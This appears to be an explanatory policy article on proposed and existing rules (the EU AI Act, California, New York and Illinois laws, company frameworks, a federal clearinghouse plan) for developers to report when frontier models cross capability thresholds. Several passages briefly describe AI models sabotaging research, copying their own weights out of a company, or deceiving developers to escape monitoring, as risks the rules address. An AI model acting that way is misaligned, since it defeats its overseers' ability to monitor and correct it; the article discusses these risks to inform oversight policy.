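# Proposals for AI developers to notify and brief governments when models cross capability thresholds

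## What a capability notice is and why it is proposed

A capability notice is a developer's report to a government that an AI model has crossed, or is about to cross, a dangerous level of ability, whether or not the model has done any harm. The reports would come from frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. These companies learn what a new model can do weeks or months before anyone else. Supporters of capability notices want officials to have some of that knowledge in time to use it, for instance to repair vulnerable software or tighten security around the model. They disagree about who should receive a notice and what powers the recipient should have.

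### From training to release

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. During this stage the developer tracks the model's "loss", a measure of how well it compresses text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems and is rewarded for success. By this point the developer knows how much computing power the run used and has tested several intermediate versions. A government learns these things only if a rule requires the company to report them or the company volunteers them.

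Developers begin testing a model for dangerous abilities during training and continue afterward. Staff and outside specialists test whether it can help with weapons, hack or act on its own, often using a version without safeguards, since safeguards can hide what the model can do. The developer then deploys the model internally, for use inside the company, before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the evaluation group Apollo Research, is based on the expectation that the most advanced systems will always be deployed internally first.

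Anthropic's system card of April 2026 (the technical report that accompanies a new model) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, a model of early 2026, went through all of these stages. Early signs in training suggested very strong general abilities. This worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February. Testing then showed that the model could, without human help, find and exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic decided to give the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive work.

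Anthropic published the system card more than five weeks after it began using the model internally. Some officials learned of the model sooner, but only because Anthropic had chosen to include government organisations among its outside testers. Anthropic also learned things from internal use that its tests had missed, including weaknesses in its own safety procedures. A single report at the end of formal testing would therefore leave out what the developer learns afterwards.

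If a developer has to report a model only when releasing it publicly, it may never report a model it keeps internal. Charts that Kaplan published in December 2026 include three models, from August, September and November, that Anthropic had not released. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the November model scored well above the company's best released model.

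METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, gives three reasons in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) why a model can be dangerous even when nobody outside the company can use it. Thieves could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Employees could misuse the model in secret. The model could also pursue goals its makers never intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside machines. METR adds that theft, unlike the other dangers, remains a risk after the company stops using the model, because the weights are worth stealing for as long as they exist.

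### Thresholds, notices and briefings

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator judges that a model needs new safeguards or a report. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment gives the example of a model that can advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer of such a model must be able to keep users from extracting that advice and to keep terrorists from obtaining the weights. A developer that can do neither should not deploy or even store the model.

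Testing conclusively whether a model has crossed this line would require building the weapon, so developers use easier tests, such as questions on chemistry and biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably well short of the threshold, provided the testers made a serious effort to get its best performance, but a pass is much weaker evidence that a model has crossed it. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, in which the developer acts when tests suggest that the threshold is near, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it. This is why a rule for capability notices includes the words "about to cross", which cause most of the difficulty in writing it.

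By contrast, a developer files an incident report with a government after something has gone wrong, such as a theft of weights or a model acting outside its limits. Incident reports alone could therefore leave a government unaware of a very dangerous model that has not yet been involved in an incident.

Technical briefings and early access often appear alongside notices. In a technical briefing, a developer's staff explain a model's abilities, test results and safeguards to officials and answer their questions. Early access lets government testers use a model before its release. The testers are likely to come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or from CAISI, the US Commerce Department centre that does similar work. According to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a US executive order of June 2026 invites developers to share certain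 models with the federal government up to 30 days before other partners receive them. A notice gives officials the developer's conclusion, and a briefing lets them question it. Only early access lets them check it for themselves, which requires skilled staff and time.

None of the three requires publication. METR compares disclosing dangerous capabilities to disclosing software flaws, where responsible disclosure does not mean announcing a flaw as soon as someone finds it.

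### Four triggers, and a model that does the research

Any reporting rule needs a trigger that obliges the developer to report. The trigger could be the computing power used in training, the model's measured capability, an incident, or a scheduled date. To see how these differ, suppose a developer has an unreleased model that, over a few months, goes from assisting its researchers to doing most of the company's AI research. It proposes experiments, writes the code, runs the tests and interprets the results. Nothing has leaked and no one has been hurt.

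*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that developers can measure computing power easily and forecast it before a training run is far along. The paper also calls it a very imperfect proxy for risk and recommends using it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. In this case, the filter may well miss the model. The best-known threshold, from a 2023 US order, was 10^26 operations. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than that, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. A lower threshold, such as the 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act, would probably cover the model, but it would also cover many others, and the model would cross it during training, months before it took over any research.

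Measurements of pretraining alone also miss capability gained in later training. For example, Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

A trigger based on measured capability fits the case best, if the threshold is in the right place. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one. That measures speed, whereas "most of the research" describes a share of the work, so a model could do most of the research without crossing the threshold. Suppose a model takes over 60 per cent of the work and does it *s* times as fast as people did, with tasks following one after another. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of roughly 1/(0.4 + 0.6/*s*). If the model works at three times human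 speed, the factor is about 1.7, which is less than the doubling the threshold requires. At ten times human speed, it is about 2.2, which is enough to cross it.

The trigger also depends on someone deciding that the evidence is good enough. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the research threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold. A company can also move most of its research to a model without changing the model, just by giving it more computers and more freedom. A test run once, before internal deployment, would not detect that change.

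If developers must report only incidents, a company that sees its research going well has nothing to report until someone steals the model's weights or the model does something it should not.

Under a fixed schedule, officials do get a report, but it comes late. If reports are due every three months and the model is equally likely to reach the critical point on any day, officials wait six weeks on average and three months at worst. Even then, they learn of it only if the report has to cover unreleased models and say whether people or AI systems are doing the research. Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports on its models, and the most capable model in the one before the Mythos system card was the weaker Claude Opus 4.6. An advantage of schedules is that outsiders can tell when a report is missing, whereas they cannot tell when a developer has failed to send a capability notice because they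 do not know that one was due.

A government could combine triggers. Koessler and colleagues lean toward using compute to identify the models worth watching and capability to decide when extra safeguards are necessary. A regular report could add figures that show a trend, such as the share of research that AI performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed this measure, among others, in September 2026.

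### Why the months before transformative AI matter

The research case is also the main reason for urgency. Transformative AI means AI that would change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. One route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described the company as partway along this route. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May, but people still chose most of the goals and judged which results to trust.

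If AI speeds up AI research, the time between a warning and its consequences shrinks. According to the same Anthropic essay, the length of software task that models can reliably complete had been doubling every seven months and was now doubling roughly every four. If a government needs six months to respond to a notice, the models it faces by then will handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as those in the warning at the older rate, and about 2.8 times as long at the newer one. The rate may not hold steady, either. AP (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier.

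The trend could also stall. Anthropic acknowledges that chips and energy could run short, or that good research judgment may not come from scale. It thinks a stall is unlikely, though it is not a neutral judge of its own prospects. If progress does slow, governments will have spent some effort on notices that were not urgent. They would be worse off if progress kept accelerating without notices, because the time to prepare would pass before they knew of it.

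That period is now called a safety window. It is the weeks or months before transformative AI in which developers or governments hold back progress in order to prepare. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one form of it in November 2026. Laboratories would adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own data and argued that loss alone makes a poor limit. Both men were discussing what companies might do using data that companies hold. A government might want to use the same weeks to guard the weights, warn the operators of vital systems or negotiate with other states, but it can do so only if it knows that the window has opened. Few of the people involved have had any practice, either. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported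 in May that Anthropic's research agenda includes the question of how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, to test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments.

### Origins

The idea took shape in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and that regulators therefore need registration and reporting requirements to see how models are being developed. That July, leading developers promised the White House that they would test their models before release and work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October, required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations, the security of the resulting weights, and the results of safety tests. The amount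 of compute triggered the reporting, but the test results would give the government information about capability. At the Seoul summit of 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The companies kept their thresholds, but no federal order now required them to tell the government when a model crossed one.

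### The dispute

Some proposals to close that gap would make notice a legal duty and send every report to a clearinghouse, one office that judges its urgency and passes it to the agencies able to respond. Others prefer voluntary early access and confidential briefings, which depend on trust between companies and officials. Advocates of stricter rules see little point in telling a government about a dangerous model unless the government can halt it. Some critics of private notice want the public to be told as well, while others fear what officials might do with exclusive knowledge of a powerful system. Much of the disagreement is factual, over whether developers would recognise that a model had crossed a threshold and report it in time, and whether officials could understand the report and act on it within weeks.

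## What laws and company policies already require developers to report

The European Union and three American states have passed laws that require frontier developers to report to a government. Most of these reports are due after an incident or on a set date. The EU also requires a notice about the model itself, but in practice the computing power used in training determines when the developer must send it. None of the laws clearly requires a developer to report, within a fixed number of days, that a model it keeps in-house has reached a dangerous level of capability.

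| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notice | Model matches the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 operations | Two weeks after meeting the test, or after learning that the model will meet it | European Commission | 3% of global annual turnover | Covered during training if bound for the EU market; disputed if kept internal |
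| EU AI Act, incidents | Serious incident involving the model | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 3% of global annual turnover | Covered across the life cycle, if the Act applies to the model |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority in the 24-hour case | $1 million per violation | Incidents covered; summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months |
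| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | New office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Incidents covered; confidential summaries every three months |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | State emergency agency and Attorney General; police or a safety authority in the 24-hour case | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Regular summaries of internal-use risk; yearly outside audits from 2028 |

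At the U.S. federal level, the June 2026 executive order makes participation voluntary for developers, and the AI Incident Reporting Act is a proposal.

### The European notice

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must then notify the Commission "without delay" and within two weeks at the latest. The notification must include the information that shows the model meets the test, according to the official text, the European Commission's *Article 52*.

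The two weeks can also start earlier, when the provider learns that the model *will* meet the test. The reason, according to Recital 112 of the Act (an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), is that training takes a lot of planning and developers allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before a run ends that it will pass the threshold. European law therefore already has an "about to cross" trigger. Tying the trigger to computing power, which developers can forecast, avoids most of the difficulty of writing one.

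Because the notice comes so early, it contains little about what the model can do. Suppose a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations proceeds at a constant rate for 100 days. It passes 10^25 on the fifth day, so the notice is due by day 19 even if the developer did not foresee the crossing. The finished model does not exist yet, so nobody has tested it for hacking or weapons knowledge, and the Commission learns little more than that a large model is on its way.

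A provider can argue in its notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects this argument, the full duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This allows the Act to cover small but very capable models, but only if the Commission or the panel learns about them.

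The notification duty has applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later, and providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3 per cent of global annual turnover, according to the compliance site SAIG. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, far more than any of the American penalties.

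### What the Code of Practice adds

Much of the information about capability comes through the Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the Act. Those that do not sign must show compliance in some other way. The Code's chapter on safety and security, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires two documents that relate to capability thresholds.

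The first is a Framework, which describes how the company manages risk across all its models. Signatories must define tiers of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company must finalise the Framework within four weeks of its Article 52 notice, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, which includes the estimate.

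The second document is a Model Report, due by the time the model goes on the market. It contains evaluation results, sample outputs from the tests and the company's reasons for judging the risk acceptable. It must also describe how the company has used the model, including any use in developing other models. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, so a thorough report would address that ability directly. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay.

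Signatories must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their safety case, such as further training, new tools or more computing power when the model runs. This is closer to a capability notice than anything in the Act itself. But signatories have "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update, and five business days to send it once they have approved it. They also decide whether a change is material, and the only update required on a fixed schedule is one every six months for their most capable models on the market.

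The Code sets firmer deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The five-day deadline covers theft of the model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the company, even if nobody is hurt.

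### Whether the Act reaches a model that stays inside the company

A developer must send the Commission the Article 52 notice for a model it intends to sell in Europe, even if the model is still in training. The law is less clear about models the developer never intends to release. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats this as an open question and sets out the arguments on each side.

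The argument that the Act does not cover internal use starts with its wording. The Act applies to general-purpose models that a provider places "on the market", which does not seem to include use by the provider's own staff. Its definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 adds that the duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

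Pistillo, by contrast, considers reading "placing on the market" broadly enough to include use in the provider's own business, but finds another argument for coverage more persuasive. Under a different sentence of Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it for the provider's "own use". A model needs access to code, computers and tools to do useful research, and connecting it to them turns it into a system. On this reading, the Act covers a frontier model once staff begin using it in earnest. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would have the odd result of covering a company's weaker, specialised internal systems while exempting its most capable ones.

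The European Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that uses a model internally to design its next commercial model could argue that no customer depends on that research. The Commission could reply that the research is how the company makes its product. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

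A provider might keep the model on American servers for American staff, but Pistillo argues that the Act could still apply if employees in Europe use the model or the research it produces. A developer with no European researchers would have a stronger argument that the Act does not apply.

The Act could cover an internally used model without requiring the company to disclose much about it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, think that most such models would come under the Act once the company integrates them into a system. But they read the Code as requiring the detailed Model Report only for models released on the market. On that reading, the AI Office would receive the company's general Framework and reports of any serious incidents, but no report on what a purely internal model can do.

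### The three state laws

California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two were patterned on it. Its main requirement is that developers report any "critical safety incident", a term that California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines narrowly. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control of a model, or tampering with or theft of its weights, that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

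Only the last of these can happen before anyone suffers harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and quietly kept them, the developer would have five days to report the theft under the EU Code, but would have nothing to report in California until the theft led to an injury. That is a serious weakness in a law meant to give early warning, because the harm from stolen weights may come long after the theft and be hard to trace back to it.

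The incident duty also covers only frontier models, which the law defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer's best internal model used less than that, the law encourages the developer to report incidents involving it but does not require this, however capable the model is.

SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summary is due every three months unless the developer specifies "another reasonable schedule" in writing. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with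 a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or the model evading control. Automated research is not on that list, so the summary has to discuss it only if the developer concludes that it raises one of the listed dangers.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for false or misleading statements, according to McGuireWoods (2025). The law excuses a false statement about risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

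New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or forming a reasonable belief that it did, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. Without the reasonable-belief provision, a company could delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each one after that, under a penalty clause quoted in a later New York State Senate bill.

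New York also requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew every two years. Kwon and Casper see this as a partial remedy for a circular problem, in which a regulator needs information to establish that a company is covered but can demand it only from covered companies. The state learns from registration which companies to watch, but not which unreleased models they have.

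Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, with the same 72-hour and 24-hour reporting limits as New York. The 72-hour limit starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers report to the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General. The agency also receives regular summaries of risk assessments on internal use, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The technology vendor Carahsoft lists the same scale of fines as New York's.

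The new element is a yearly audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that independent auditors will examine each large developer from 2028, and that the agency and the Attorney General can request the full report. The company only has to publish a high-level summary. An audit could reveal that a developer kept a poor record of its own thresholds or ignored them, but only months after the event, so it would help with early warning mainly by making concealment riskier.

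Kwon and Casper identify several weaknesses in the California and New York rules on internal use. Both laws require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Staff may move gradually from experimenting with a model to relying on it, leaving no clear date when internal deployment began. Regulators receive summaries without the underlying test data and cannot independently check them. An internal model can also change a great deal between reports. In one of the paper's examples, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March its abilities may be very different, even though no single change was material by the company's own definition.

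Some of this vagueness exists because using a model for research inside an AI company is both ordinary work and a way of testing the model. A strict rule could require a report each time an engineer tried something new, and Kwon and Casper accept that it might discourage useful experiments. The three-month summary is a compromise that takes companies little effort. It gives officials a general picture of internal risk, but probably too late for them to act on a sudden jump in capability.

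### What the companies have promised

Company safety policies could fill this gap because they are built around capability thresholds. Pistillo notes that frontier developers have adopted thresholds specifically for automated AI research. But these thresholds mostly determine what the company itself will do, such as tighten security or delay a release. Clauses on telling a government are fewer and shorter. Companies also rewrite their policies often, so each clause applies only to the dated version that contains it.

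Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained the firmest of these promises. The company said it "will notify" a relevant US government entity if a model required stronger protections than its ASL-2 standard, the baseline safeguards it then applied to its models. The promise depends on a model's capabilities and applies whether or not the company releases the model, but it doesn't specify an agency or a deadline. Anthropic has since changed other parts of the policy. For example, its research threshold used to depend on whether a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, not on how much the model sped up progress.

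When Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, it was still exploring how it might alert outside bodies when a model met a threshold. In the February 2025 version, the company said it would "aim to share" information with appropriate government authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The newer wording is stronger, but it applies only after Google has judged its own safeguards inadequate, not whenever a model crosses the threshold.

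xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 covered emergencies. If the company learned of an imminent threat of a seriously harmful event, the steps it might take included notifying law enforcement. It therefore named a type of recipient, but its trigger was closer to that of an incident report than to a capability notice.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 committed the company to publishing test results for major releases and described a role for outside evaluators, but it made no standing promise to notify a government when a model crossed a threshold. Meta's framework of February 2025 called for halting development and restricting access when a model reached the highest level of risk, but it also did not require the company to inform officials. Meta's 2026 policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, does define internal deployment, as models "exclusively available to Meta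 personnel" (quoted in Pistillo).

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, so the state's Attorney General could now seek a penalty from a company that promises in its framework to notify the government and then doesn't. A clause saying only that the company will "aim to" notify the government would be much harder to enforce. The law does not require a framework to include either kind of clause, so careful lawyers may advise a company to promise less. A company can also remove an existing clause, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

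### One model under all the rules

Suppose that on 1 March 2027, when all four laws will be in force, a large developer finds that an unreleased model can do most of the developer's AI research. The developer used 2 × 10^26 operations to train the model. It has staff in California, New York, Illinois and Paris, and it has signed the EU Code. Nobody has stolen the weights, the model has stayed within its limits, and the developer has no plans to release it.

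The Commission may already know that the model exists, because a notice was due before or during training if the developer originally meant to sell it in Europe. The discovery on 1 March does not require a second notice, since Article 52 covers the model's entry into the systemic-risk class, not capabilities it gains afterwards. If the developer always meant to keep the model internal, it can argue that it never owed a notice.

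Whether the developer must now report to the AI Office depends on the scope of the rules, which is unsettled. On the broader reading that Pistillo describes, the model went "on the market" when staff in Paris began using it as part of a working system. A Model Report might have been due then, and the developer would need to update it within a reasonable time to include the new finding. On the narrower reading, no Model Report is due.

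The AI Office might still find out indirectly. A signatory must reassess its Framework if the way it develops models is about to change so much that the risks could become unacceptable, and having a model take over the research might well be such a change. The report on the company's best *released* model must describe how the company plans to develop that model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. If the company last updated that report at the end of February, the next update would normally be due by the end of August.

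In California, the company has no incident to report. If it sent its last summary of internal risk on 28 February and keeps to a three-month schedule, the next one is due at the end of May, 13 weeks after the discovery. The summary must mention the research model only if the company has assessed that model for catastrophic risk. New York's financial regulator receives its summary on a similar schedule, and the Illinois emergency agency receives one on its next regular date. The Illinois auditors do not start work until 2028.

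No federal agency is on the list. A company bound by Anthropic's 2024 promise would have to tell some part of the US government about a model able to automate research, because such a model would have needed more than ASL-2 protection. The company could choose the agency and the date. Google's 2025 clause would apply only if the company also judged the danger to be unmitigated, and xAI's only if the threat were imminent. Neither OpenAI's nor Meta's 2025 policy would require the company to tell the government.

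Small changes to the facts would significantly change the developer's reporting duties. If the model had deceived its developers to escape monitoring while doing the research, and this had materially increased the risk of catastrophe, the developer would have to tell California within 15 days. It would also have to tell New York within 72 hours, assuming New York's definition of an incident follows California's. If the developer had trained the model with 8 × 10^25 operations, California's law would not cover the model, even though its abilities would be the same. The model would still be well above the European threshold.

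The earliest report the law requires therefore comes when a developer is planning a training run, before anyone knows what the model can do, and the fastest is required after something has gone wrong. A capability notice is meant to report the discovery that a model has crossed a threshold, which happens between those two points. A developer could obey every American rule and still not tell officials about that discovery for a full quarter.

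### How much of this the public can see

No company has yet had to file anything under the New York or Illinois laws, because their reporting duties begin on 1 January 2027. California and the EU can already receive reports, but keep most of them confidential.

SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law. It allows officials to pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the clause that permits this does not mention internal-use summaries. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict those summaries to staff who need to see them. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year. New York will publish similar information from 2028, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a comparable state report that must leave out trade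 secrets and sensitive security information.

In Europe, developers send their notices, incident reports and Model Reports through a secure platform called EU SEND. The public can see somewhat more of this reporting in Europe, because the Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. The list would show which models had entered this class, but not what their developers had said about them. Signatories of the Code must also publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

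The most visible product of these laws is the transparency report that California requires when a developer releases a new frontier model, which may be part of an ordinary system card. The lack of public information about the confidential channels is weak evidence of how much they are used, since a state office might have received no incident reports, or several that it may not describe. Even the yearly figures may reveal little, because there are so few developers to report on that publishing much detail about an incident could easily identify the company involved. The chairs who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under it.

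## The case for a legal duty to report to one government clearinghouse

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model has good reasons to keep quiet. Officials might leak its trade secrets, regulators might use the report against it, and the news could hurt its reputation. Reporting mostly benefits others, such as power grid operators and public health agencies. Supporters of a legal duty therefore expect voluntary reporting to fall short even among well-meaning companies. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) developed this view in detail in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, after interviewing 66 experts from government, industry, research and civil society. They want Congress to require reports and name one office to receive them.

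A duty would also ease companies' worry that reporting voluntarily could hurt them while their rivals stay silent, because all of them would take the same risk. The duty would not limit what a company does with its model. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a shorter memo addressed to Congress, stress that their plan places no restrictions on how companies operate.

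With a single office, developers would know whom to notify. A model that can help design a pathogen concerns health officials, the military and the Department of Homeland Security, and a company may have no contacts in any of them. Under a single-office system, the company would have one form to fill in and one relationship to maintain. The office could also compare reports, so it would notice if three developers reached the same ability within a month. The developers might not find this out themselves, because concerns about antitrust law and trade secrets discourage them from sharing test results. The federal government already runs offices of this kind, including FinCEN, which collects reports of suspicious transactions from banks.

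### From finder to defender

O'Brien and colleagues call anyone who first identifies a dangerous ability a "finder". Many finders would be a developer's own staff or evaluators that work with it, such as METR, but government testers and independent researchers count too. The legal duty to report would fall only on developers of the most powerful models. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest applying it to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and letting officials move the threshold to 10^25 or 10^27 as conditions change. Officials might lower it, for example, if better algorithms let developers train more capable models with less computing power.

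Other finders would report voluntarily, with legal protection, which some of them badly need. A tester who gets a model to work out nuclear secrets could face prosecution for receiving them, and a chemist who makes a controlled substance to check a model's recipe may be committing a crime. A researcher with no trusted place to send such a finding may publish it, which alerts attackers as well as defenders.

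The report would list every test for dangerous abilities that the developer ran during training and before release, with the results and the size of the testing effort. It would also describe the developer's safeguards and emergency plans, how much computing power the training took, and where the computers are. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, because a thief could use them to build a competing system. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that officials also consider how to use forecasts of planned models' abilities, which would cover models that are about to cross a threshold. They want a deadline for reports but do not choose one. They cite two cybersecurity rules as precedents, which give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report an incident and federal agencies one hour.

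The clearinghouse would then judge how urgent the report is. O'Brien and colleagues would adapt a method that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses for software flaws. CISA staff consider factors such as how much damage a flaw could do and whether attackers could automate its use, then assign it one of four levels: Track, Track*, Attend or Act. O'Brien and colleagues prefer this to the better-known severity score out of ten because each level corresponds to a next step for staff. An AI version would need agreed definitions, since one official might take "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand. Reports from developers and known evaluators could carry an electronic signature that moves them to the front of the queue.

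Several of the interviewed experts warned that sorting reports one at a time can miss abilities that grow in small steps, because no single report looks urgent even when a year of them adds up to something alarming. Their remedy is continuous monitoring, which needs many more staff. O'Brien and colleagues propose starting with a system closer to a fire alarm and expanding it if the evidence of danger grows.

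After sorting a report, the clearinghouse would send it to the standing group of "defenders" for that type of danger, made up of agencies and companies able to reduce it. The Department of Health and Human Services would lead the group for biological weapons, Homeland Security for chemical weapons, and the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological weapons. CISA would lead on both cyberattacks and political manipulation. If a capability threatened hundreds of deaths or more, the President and the National Security Council would also be told. Defenders could repair vulnerable software, ask companies that make DNA to screen orders more carefully, press the developer to guard its weights, or have other developers test models of similar scale.

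No existing agency is an obvious lead for models that act or improve themselves without human direction, so O'Brien and colleagues give that job to a team inside the clearinghouse. The clearinghouse, which is designed to pass reports to specialists, would therefore have to handle the most unfamiliar danger itself. This team would probably handle the model described in earlier sections that takes over its developer's research.

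The public would learn last, because the design is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before news of the ability spreads. It sets no date for publication.

### Which office

O'Brien and colleagues found no obvious home for the clearinghouse and compared four candidates. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was already receiving reports under Executive Order 14110. The US AI Safety Institute, also in Commerce and since renamed CAISI, had the most expertise in AI safety and belonged to a non-regulatory agency, which might make companies less nervous. CISA had long passed warnings about cyber threats between companies and agencies. A small office in the Department of Energy had access to the national laboratories and their classified testing facilities.

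Kraprayoon and colleagues chose BIS, citing the reports it already received, its knowledge of AI hardware from enforcing export controls, and its contacts with the companies that supply computing power. The first reason lapsed when President Trump rescinded the order that required those reports. That strengthens the case for CAISI, whose testers can understand a technical report. But if companies trust CAISI because it cannot punish them, some other office would have to enforce the duty.

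The memo puts the cost at $8 million a year, mostly for 15 staff, to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Ten developers that test their models every quarter in each of the six risk areas would exceed the lower figure, filing 240 reports a year before counting any from outsiders. At 1,000 reports, each employee would handle about 67 a year, which is manageable if most are routine but leaves little time for checking a developer's results.

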